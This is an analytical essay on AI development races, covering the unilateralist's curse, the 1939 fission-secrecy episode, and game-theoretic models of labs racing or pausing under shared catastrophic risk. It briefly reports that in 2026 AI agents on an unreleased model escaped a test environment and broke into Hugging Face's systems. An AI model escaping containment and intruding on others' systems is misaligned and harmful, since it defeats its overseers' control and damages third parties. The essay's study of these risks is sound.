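A lab leader may read too much into a run of safe releases. Suppose he starts out thinking it equally likely that each release carries a 1% risk of disaster or a 0.1% risk. Ten releases without a disaster are nearly as likely in either case, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, his confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to 52%. Most people would feel much more reassured than that after ten successes.

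Setting a fixed limit in advance is the obvious protection, but companies can change their limits. Nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when a model called for caution, then changed them as competition increased, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article. Some of these changes may have been sensible, since early thresholds were partly guesswork. But a company that can redraw its own limit will be most tempted to do so when the limit would start to restrict it. Altman says that a 10% risk of extinction is unacceptable, but also that he doesn't know how anyone could estimate the risk, so it's unclear what evidence would convince him that he had reached his limit.

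Events can still shock a leader into changing course. In the summer of 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman told Fortune that the agents' behaviour had surprised him and had led to the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. This largely matches Shah's 2019 prediction that a survivable failure would be followed by a response. Altman's surprise is also evidence that the head of a leading lab had misjudged what his own systems would do. Christiano is more pessimistic. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he says that events in recent months have roughly matched what he would expect to see shortly before something really bad happened.

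### One optimist is enough

Even if every leader is honest, well informed and as likely to overestimate the danger as to underestimate it, the group will still go ahead too often when each of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

It resembles a problem economists know from auctions. When many people bid for an object of uncertain value, the winner has usually overestimated it and pays too much. With a dangerous project, the person who acts is the one who has most overestimated its benefits. The others may judge it correctly, but their judgement makes no difference once he has acted. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some, thinking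 that a few would do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

In the model, a project has a true value V for the world, which nobody knows. Each of N actors forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is less than x, then one actor holds back from a harmful project with probability F(−V). All N hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

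P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose a project's true value is −1 and actors' errors in estimating it follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor then wrongly goes ahead only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With ten, it is 82%. The table also gives figures for projects two and three times as harmful.

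| Number of actors | True value −1 | True value −2 | True value −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |

The curse is strongest when people's errors are about as large as the harm. If a project is obviously terrible, even 20 actors will nearly always leave it alone. Whether advanced AI falls on the left or the right of the table depends on how obvious the danger is, and the leaders' estimates suggest that it isn't obvious at all.

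Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but the arithmetic is the same for selfish leaders who would all die in the same catastrophe. Each leader goes ahead if he thinks the project is good for him. If riches and fame also tempt each leader to accept a slightly bad gamble, for example any project he estimates at better than −0.5, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%. An actor who is indifferent to the harm can go ahead even without misjudging the danger.

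The model's least realistic assumption is that leaders' errors are independent. Lab leaders read the same research, hire from the same small pool and talk to one another, so they will often be wrong together. If their errors were identical, ten leaders would behave as one and go ahead wrongly 16% of the time. The true figure for ten similar leaders would lie between that and 82%, the figure for independent errors. But when all the leaders make the same mistake, none of them will argue against it.

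### Lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, someone who could act alone for the common good should become just enough less likely to do so that the group no longer acts too often.

Actors can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. This fails if they can't identify one another, or if the information is dangerous to share. People can also still disagree after hearing the same facts, because they start from different beliefs. The economist Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people can't knowingly go on disagreeing assumes that they start from the same beliefs.

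An actor who can't consult anyone can still require a higher estimate of a project's value before going ahead. To set this threshold, he asks what the project would be worth if his estimate were the highest of all, since that is when his choice matters. In the paper's example, good and bad projects are equally common and their values vary as much as people's errors do. Two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. For a project with a true value of −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead from 50% to 9%. It also cuts the chance that a worthwhile project with a true value of +0.5 goes ahead, from 99% to 77%.

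People who won't change their minds can still agree to let someone else decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of five people act, cuts the chance of wrongly going ahead with the −1 project from 58% to 16%. A majority vote cuts it to 3%, because three people would have to make the same large mistake. Where nobody can hold a vote, each actor can imagine one and abide by the result he expects. American microbiologists restrained themselves as a group in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms). They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced safety guidelines.

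Voting raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to carry out a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and so never developed the means. Leaving them out of the vote makes a decision to go ahead more likely. A vote among frontier AI labs, for example, would exclude everyone who had refused to build one. They also describe a case in which four nations will abide by a vote on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), while a fifth wants to vote but intends to proceed whatever the result. Excluding the fifth nation may be fair, but it won't stop that nation from proceeding. National law has a similar limit, because the country that views a project most favourably will be the one that permits it.

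### Would rational leaders avoid it?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on an internet forum, objects that the curse affects only people who act naively on their own estimates. The argument comes from a 1998 model of jury voting by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. If a conviction requires unanimity, a juror's vote matters only when all the others want to convict, so she should consider what their agreement implies about the evidence. A scientist deciding whether to publish a risky discovery is in a similar position. His decision matters only if everyone else has kept quiet, and their silence suggests they think publication would do harm, so he should keep quiet too.

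But if everyone reasons like this, silence is no longer evidence of what anyone thinks, and he may as well trust his own judgement again. The way out is an equilibrium in which people who favour publication publish only some of the time. The essay gives the example of 15 scientists whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, and who start with no idea whether publication would be good or bad. Publishing a harmful paper and withholding a useful one are equally bad. In equilibrium, each scientist with a favourable impression should publish with a probability of about 15%. A harmful paper then appears 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they all simply follow their own impressions. A useful paper fails to appear 18% of the time.

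This is a real but modest improvement. Averaged over good and bad papers, the 15 rational scientists make the wrong choice 30% of the time. One of them deciding alone would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote of all 15 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The essay calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends collaboration.

The essay cites two studies of whether people reason this way in practice. In a jury experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), individuals responded to the strategic logic, although the theory predicted the groups' verdicts less well. In a study of federal auctions by Hendricks and colleagues (2003), firms bid with impressive rationality. But a lab leader can't learn from wrongly launching a fatal system the way firms that bid repeatedly can learn from overpaying. His rivals' inaction is also supposed to make him reconsider,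 but he may never observe it, because he can see them building the same thing.

### Mavericks and vetoes

Lone action has often turned out well. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum essay, lists people who were right to defy those around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of American missiles to be false. The essay argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, such as loyalty to friends and the threat of prison, and that a principle of conformity would add to it.

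Bostrom and colleagues largely accept the history. They concede that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking documents about the Vietnam War that most of his peers would presumably have kept secret. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They add that the curse could even have done good overall if older societies were far too deferential for other reasons.

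The harm a mistake could do seems more important than how often lone actors have been right. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily, and their colleagues would eventually have noticed. Petrov also decided alone, but he decided to hold back, and the unilateralist's curse makes such restraint too rare when a single actor can do the damage. A commenter on the essay suggests that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which preserves dissent without letting each dissenter act on it alone.

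In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, agrees with the mathematics but thinks existing institutions usually manage the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the harm. Markets likewise benefit from entrepreneurs who are mostly too optimistic. Armstrong thinks the curse matters for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, fits all three.

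Giving every actor a veto would create the opposite error, blocking projects that should go ahead. If a project is worth +1 and any of five people can block it, at least one will wrongly do so 58% of the time, by the same calculation with the sign reversed. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council as an example, since any of its five permanent members can defeat a resolution.

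Any lab can veto an AI pause that works only if every lab joins. If such a pause were worth +1 and ten labs judged it independently, it would fail 82% of the time, even though all ten wanted what was best. A pause can survive one refusal if the other labs can restrain the lab that refuses.

### The fission secret of 1939

The forum essay in praise of mavericks makes an exception for weapons technology. It says that people widely understand the harm there and that altruists acting alone are "at most a minor factor". Physicists working on uranium in 1939 are a counterexample.

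Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried since 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible. In January 1939 he learned that uranium nuclei could split, and he realized that the fragments might release neutrons, which could split more nuclei. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep any such finding secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, thought this was "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% "is not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it".

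Fermi and Szilard had much the same evidence about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible, but they disagreed about how to respond, and more information would not have settled that. Szilard later wrote that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing the possibility down, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes what happened next. By mid-March the Columbia physicists and a group in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot had each found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to delay publication. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's wish, the kind of deference Bostrom and colleagues recommend. After the French published their result, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons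 per fission, on which a chain reaction would depend.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a group in Washington agreed to withhold its future results, and Niels Bohr cooperated although he doubted that a bomb was feasible. Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now". On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

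This looks like the unilateralist's curse with very few actors, since only the Paris and Columbia groups were then doing the experiment. Joliot's group believed that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and one group's judgement was enough to defeat the plan. But the French also had motives that the model leaves out. They believed in open science on principle. They also feared that if others published first, they would lose the credit and struggle to raise money for work on nuclear power.

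The French also misjudged the other physicists. The plan for secrecy seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and Fermi had written to Joliot in February without mentioning secrecy. A news agency had also wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the same discovery. So the French assumed that the facts would come out whatever they did, but nearly everyone else had agreed to wait. Columbia made a similar mistake. Rabi found that a physicist in Illinois knew about the results and concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told that physicist and sworn him to secrecy. Partly because of this mistake, the head of the department decided to publish.

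It's less clear that publishing was the disaster Weart calls it. German chemists had helped to discover fission, German physicists could have measured the neutrons for themselves, and Germany never built a bomb. The alarm in Britain also didn't depend only on the French. Bostrom and colleagues credit the British bomb project to Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had noticed the same possibility. He vowed to tell nobody but changed his mind when war broke out, and later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

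Secrecy about a narrower fact probably did matter. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a suitable moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but this time the department head sided with Szilard. German scientists measured carbon's neutron absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of. Publishing the American figure might have corrected their mistake.

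That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The committee soon controlled everything American journals published on the subject, without government help. By then German troops were overrunning France, and few physicists still needed convincing. Breit's plan was also easier to carry out than Szilard's, which had required the consent of every laboratory that might make the discovery. Breit needed only the editors to agree, and a physicist who disagreed had almost nowhere else to publish.

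## Why a catastrophe that everyone shares may not deter a race

Joliot's group published in 1939 partly because they thought the facts would come out anyway. A lab leader who sees the danger of AI clearly can similarly think that his rivals will continue even if he stops. He then has reason to doubt premise 4, that stopping lowers his own danger, because a catastrophe at another lab would kill him too.

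In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race between teams that can each gain speed by giving up safety. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will work without causing a disaster. The team with the highest score for capability minus safety wins. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, and the extra risk it adds matters only if it does win. If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each of n teams settles on a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1, where μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams produce a 50% risk of disaster and five produce an 80% risk. Halving the enmity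 removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. The model gives every disaster the same value, so it can't show whether a worse disaster would make the teams more careful.

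### How the cost of ruin cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that the prospect of even a very large shared catastrophe might make no difference to whether competitors stop. Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, studies preemption, which means acting early so that a rival doesn't act first. His model has two players, such as the United States and China, each deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI.

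The prize for deploying a safe AI is worth V, and deploying it costs I. The AI is safe with probability p. If it is unsafe, ruin costs each player D. The leader is the player who deploys first, and the follower, who didn't, gets a share S of the prize. On average, the two players receive:

Leader: (1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

Follower: S × p × V − (1 − p) × D

The term for ruin, (1 − p) × D, is the same in both lines, because a global catastrophe doesn't spare the player who waited. A player races when leading pays better than following. To find the point where the two are equally good, Tan sets one line equal to the other. The ruin term then drops out, which leaves

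V = I / ((1 − 2S) × p).

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deploying costs 10, and the AI is 80% likely to be safe. Each player will race once the prize is worth more than 10/0.8, or 12.5. This threshold is the same whether ruin would mean a loss of 100 or a million.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 30 and ruin is a loss of 100. The leader expects 24 − 20 − 10, a loss of 6, while the follower expects a loss of 20, so leading is better by 14. If ruin is a loss of 1,000 instead, the leader expects to lose 186 and the follower 200, so leading is still better by 14.

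A player with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, which is worth zero. He would deploy only if the prize were large enough to make up for the risk of ruin, so his threshold is (I + (1 − p) × D) / ((1 − S) × p). Someone who cared about both players would count the loss from ruin twice and require an even larger prize.

| Cost of ruin to each player | Prize at which a player races | Prize at which the leader breaks even | Prize at which the two players together break even |
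|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". When the prize is in this range, a player expects to lose by deploying, but to lose even more if the rival deploys first. The region is 25 wide when the loss from ruin is 100, and 250 wide when the loss is 1,000. (Tan's paper gives the width the wrong sign by subtracting the larger threshold from the smaller, but its conclusion that the region widens is correct.) If AI becomes more valuable over time, the prize will pass the racing threshold long before a player can expect to gain by deploying.

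The last column understates the harm to society, because it counts only two losers out of about eight billion.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability only partly cancels out, because a winner collects the prize only if the AI is safe. If the chance of safety falls from 80% to 50%, the racing threshold rises from 12.5 to 20, and at a 10% chance it reaches 100. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Tan's players would also stop in that case, because nobody could collect the prize, but they would keep racing at much worse odds than most people would tolerate.

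Shared benefits also cancel out, although Tan's model doesn't include them. If a rival's AI cured ageing, a leader who had stopped would presumably get the treatment too, so the hope of a longer life gives him no reason to launch first. Only what a winner keeps for himself, such as wealth, power and fame, can give him a reason. These motives may be weak, but if he is sure that the rival will launch, only the cost of deploying counts against them.

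Tan assumes that the winner takes practically everything, since the first country with such an AI would dominate the other in every field. Shah doubted that any lead would be so decisive, and the assumption matters a great deal. If the follower received 40% of the prize, the racing threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, and if the two shared it equally, neither would race at all. (Tan proposes sharing the prize deliberately, along with making developers liable for unsafe launches.)

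### Why nuclear deterrence is different

Shah and Tan both reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Shah thought the shared danger would make AI developers more careful than nuclear powers, but Tan thinks it makes deterrence fail.

In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits can expect to survive, because its enemy fears retaliation. Tan therefore gives waiting a value of zero. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − p) × D) / p, where I is the cost of the attack itself, D is the harm from nuclear war, and p is now the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. A more destructive war therefore gives a country a stronger reason not to attack. If p is 5% and I is 10, the prize would have to be worth more than 2,100 when D is 100, and more than 19,200 when D is 1,000.

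A player who waits in the AI race has no such protection. Waiting doesn't make the rival's system safer, and if that system works, the rival becomes too powerful to punish. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone and is "merely a baseline condition" of the race.

However, Tan's contrast depends largely on what each side expects the other to do. The threat of retaliation keeps the peace because it gives each country reason to believe the other will hold back. A general who was certain that enemy missiles would launch tomorrow would see little safety in waiting and might well strike first. Conversely, an AI developer who was confident that the rival would hold back could avoid the catastrophe by holding back too. Shah and Tan disagree mainly because Shah assumes that a developer who refrains has prevented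 a catastrophe, whereas Tan assumes that the rival will risk one anyway.

### When fear makes a leader race harder

Ruin cancels out exactly only if both players' systems are equally safe. Suppose that a leader thinks his own AI would be safe with probability p, but his rival's only with probability r. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading over following is

p × V − I + D × (p − r).

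Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the value to the leader of replacing his rival's more dangerous launch with his own. If he puts his own chance of safety at 80% and the rival's at 70%, the premium is 10 when ruin is a loss of 100. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so he would be willing to launch an AI with no other value. When ruin is a loss of 1,000, the premium is 100, and he would be willing to launch the same AI even if deploying cost up to 90 more.

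The leader who most fears a catastrophe therefore has the strongest reason to race, if he trusts himself more than he trusts his rival. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by several lab leaders. He says that Amodei has argued for staying at the frontier to gain influence over the industry's safety standards, and that Musk presented his own AI company as a corrective to OpenAI and Google.

*When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, makes the argument more cautiously, saying that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least careful developers catch up. In the essay's view, one lab could pause immediately, but this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion the world needs.

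If two leaders each believe that their own lab is the safer one, both will race, even though at most one of them can be right. The premium depends on a leader's opinion of his own organisation, where overconfidence is most likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs. Even a fair-minded leader would find it hard to compare his lab's safety with a rival's, since he knows much more about his own lab's precautions.

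Tan describes the saviour premium as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the two have different causes. Under the curse, the person who acts is the one with the most favourable view of the project. A leader moved by the saviour premium may think the project is terrible but act anyway because he thinks someone else would do it worse.

The premium can also work in reverse. If the leader in the example thought his own AI was 70% likely to be safe and his rival's 80%, he would race only for a prize worth more than about 29 if ruin counts as a loss of 100, or 157 if it counts as a loss of 1,000. Fear would then restrain him, as expected under the self-interest argument. But few people start an AI company believing that a competitor would build AI more safely.

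### How certain the leader must be that a rival will proceed

Tan's players choose only between leading and following. They can't choose a world in which nobody deploys, because Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". He describes a race already under way and contrasts it with models in which the players decide beforehand whether to race.

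Real leaders can't be sure what their rivals will do. The calculation that follows is not in Tan's paper, but it uses his payoffs, again with S = 0. Let q be the probability that at least one rival will proceed if the leader refrains. Refraining then costs the leader q × (1 − p) × D on average, since he faces ruin only if someone else deploys. He should deploy if

p × V − I > (1 − q) × (1 − p) × D.

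If q is 100%, the right-hand side is zero and ruin cancels out, as in Tan's model. If q is zero, the leader faces the full loss from ruin, as he would with no rival. If the prize is worth 50 and the other figures are unchanged, the left-hand side is 40 − 10, or 30. With a loss of 1,000 from ruin, the right-hand side is 200 × (1 − q), so the leader should deploy only if he is more than 85% sure that somebody else will.

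| Cost of ruin to the leader | How likely a rival must be to proceed before the leader should deploy |
|---|---|
| 100 | Any probability, because deploying is already a good bet |
| 300 | More than 50% |
| 1,000 | More than 85% |
| 10,000 | More than 98.5% |

A worse catastrophe therefore deters the leader more, unless he is certain that a rival will proceed. Assuming that the catastrophe cancels out of his decision is a good approximation only when he is nearly certain that someone else will go ahead, and the worse the catastrophe, the more certain he has to be.

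The leader can be nearly certain that some rival will proceed even if he thinks each one will probably hold back. Suppose he has ten rivals, each 80% likely to hold back. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This is above the 85% in the table, so he should deploy. With five such rivals, the chance would be only 67%, and he should refrain.

The assumption that rivals decide independently is too pessimistic for the leading labs. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Endorsing a slower pace is easier than stopping, but the timing suggests that the labs influence one another. If all ten rivals always made the same choice, the chance that any would proceed would be 20%, and the leader could safely refrain. But if there were also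 an eleventh rival who ignored the others and was 90% likely to proceed, the chance that somebody would go ahead would be 92%, and the leader would have reason to deploy after all.

A leader's own choice can also change what his rivals do. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Eli Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious. He would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Such a pause could lower q, and would also help reveal how high q is. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that stopping is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

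Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and it could verify this. Such a pause would be hard to arrange, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer who kept going in secret could take the lead. By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone.

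If every lab waits for the others to stop, each lab's continued work gives the rest a reason to think that q is high. Expectations can also favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which a mutual pause is stable.

Better information about rivals could help or harm. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, a leader would go back to weighing the full harm of ruin. But a player who learned that a rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues find that when every team knows every other team's capability, the best team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity. At the highest enmity, a lead of 0.9 gives 90% safety, but a lead of 0.1 gives only 10%. Averaged over all possible leads,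 the teams cause fewer disasters if they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

### What a delay is worth

Even if a rival is certain to proceed, he may not be ready yet. In Tan's model, the chance of safety, p = 1 − e^(−λτ), rises with the time τ spent on safety research, where λ is how fast researchers learn. But when Tan compares leading with following, he gives both players the same p, as if they would launch at the same moment.

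Suppose instead that five years of research have made the AI 80% likely to be safe, and that the rival would need six more months. By the same formula, the risk of ruin would fall from 20% to 17% in that time. If ruin means a loss of 1,000, a leader who waits gains about 30 from the lower risk, which is as much as he would gain by being first to a prize worth 50. With a longer delay or a worse catastrophe, he would do better to let the rival win. This example, too, is an addition to Tan's analysis.

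Six months is a realistic figure for some rivals. Amodei says that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. But only the leading developer can delay the first dangerous launch by stopping, because if the second-placed lab stops, the first can still launch on the same day. The formula also assumes that time alone makes AI safer, whereas a rival who has just gained the lead might spend the six months making his system more powerful. The head of the leading lab would still gain six months of life by stopping, which a selfish person ought to value, though perhaps not enough to give up the prize.

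### Whether a smaller disaster would slow the race

Shah's case for restraint relied on developers learning from failures they survive, which people who write about AI risk call "warning shots". Tan predicts that a warning shot would do little by itself to slow the race, because players would only revise their estimate of D, which cancels out. If each player thought his own AI was safer, the race would speed up, since a higher D increases the saviour premium. He thinks a warning shot would work only if it were severe enough to lead to new rules that changed the payoffs.

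As evidence for his model, Tan points out that the race between America and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. The acceleration fits his model, but one would also expect it if the people in charge didn't believe the experts.

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a better test, although it was far from a disaster. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace a few days later. Tan's model does not predict these reactions, because the break-in left the prize for winning unchanged.

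The race did not stop, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, less than two months after disclosing the breach. In November, WPXI reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tan's prediction is also about the final decision to deploy a system that could be worth the whole world to the winner, which no lab has yet faced. The events of 2026 therefore count against the claim that a scare changes nothing, but they don't show that developers would hold back from that final deployment.

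Warning shots can slow a race in two ways that Tan's discussion of them leaves out. Leaders may conclude that their own systems are less likely to be safe than they had thought, which lowers their chance of collecting the prize. They also know that their rivals were scared too. Suppose a warning shot led the leader with ten independent rivals to think each was 10% likely to proceed instead of 20%. The chance that at least one would proceed would fall from 89% to 65%, and he would no longer have a selfish reason to deploy.

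## When self-interest does produce mutual restraint

In Tan's model, the cost of ruin cancels out because each player assumes the other will go ahead. Real competitors can watch each other and respond, so if one lab slows down, another might follow. Economists who allow for such responses find that selfish rivals sometimes hold back without a government forcing them to.

### Two firms that respond to each other

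*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms that care only about profit would keep AI development to a safe speed. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety, meaning the level of capability that developers know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed g, slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's AI stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing at exactly speed g, so capability never overtakes safety.

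A firm's profits rise as its own AI improves and fall as its rival's does. At full speed, its own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b. Its profits then grow at rate a − b if both firms race, and at g × (a − b) if both pace. The effective hazard is a single number for how quickly disaster tends to arrive once both firms race past the safety line.

The outcome depends on how this hazard compares with two cut-offs. An outcome is stable (an equilibrium) if neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The example in the table uses values from the paper (a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5).

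| Effective hazard | In the example | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| From there up to (1 − g)a | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing, but not perpetual racing |

If the hazard is below 0.5, neither firm has a reason to slow down, because racing adds more to its profits than the danger takes away, whatever its rival does. Each would choose to race even if the other offered to pace, so neither is trapped in a race it regrets.

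When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms earn more if both pace, but neither can achieve this alone. A firm slows down because it expects its rival to do the same and knows that speeding up again would start a race. That threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival who races. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm starts slightly ahead. If it slows down and its rival keeps racing, it loses about 1.5% of its value. By the same formulas, it would gain about 7% if the rival caught up and then began to pace too.

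Above 1, a firm with a lead gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Nobody crosses the safety line until the rival catches up, and the leading firm values this safe period more than the lead it gives up. Self-interest is enough here because the firm doesn't need to trust anyone. But this works only for a firm that is ahead, since a firm that is level with a racing rival can't make anything safer by slowing down.

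The cut-offs are high if profits are growing fast. If the example's rates are yearly, profits grow 2.7-fold a year when both firms race and 1.6-fold when both pace. The cut-off hazards of 0.5 and 1 then mean a 39% and a 63% chance of disaster within a year, so two firms would race even at a 30% yearly risk of destroying themselves. If every rate were a tenth as large, racing firms' profits would grow by about 10% a year and the cut-offs would be yearly risks of about 5% and 10%. Firms therefore hold back more readily in a slow-growing industry than in a fast-growing one like AI.

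In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs firms only their future profits. A lab leader would also lose his life, which gives him a further reason for restraint. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the losses to society. Faster progress on safety also helps because it raises the speed at which firms can safely develop AI, so a firm that keeps to that speed gives up less growth.

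Even when the hazard is high, firms may not pause if capability is already far ahead of safety, because their existing systems stay dangerous during the pause and they lose growth while they wait. In the slower industry, with a yearly risk of 9% and a discount rate of 30%, two evenly matched firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 15 months. Otherwise, both would race. A lab that intends to slow down once the danger is obvious may therefore no longer have a selfish reason to do so by then.

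### Models that rivals can't see

Each firm in this account can see how advanced the other's AI is. In practice, labs train and use models before outsiders see them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival sees it.

A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of L × (1 − g) over a rival that is still pacing. Once the rival finds out and starts to race, it can't catch up, because both firms are now going at full speed. The cheating firm keeps its lead and the extra profits until a disaster occurs. If the lag is long enough, cheating is worth more than pacing forever, so each firm has a reason to cheat first.

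The lag affects the outcome only between the two cut-offs. However long it is, firms race below the lower cut-off and pacing is stable above the upper one. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to the slower industry, again with a discount rate of 30%.

| Yearly hazard | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
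| 10% or more | Any |

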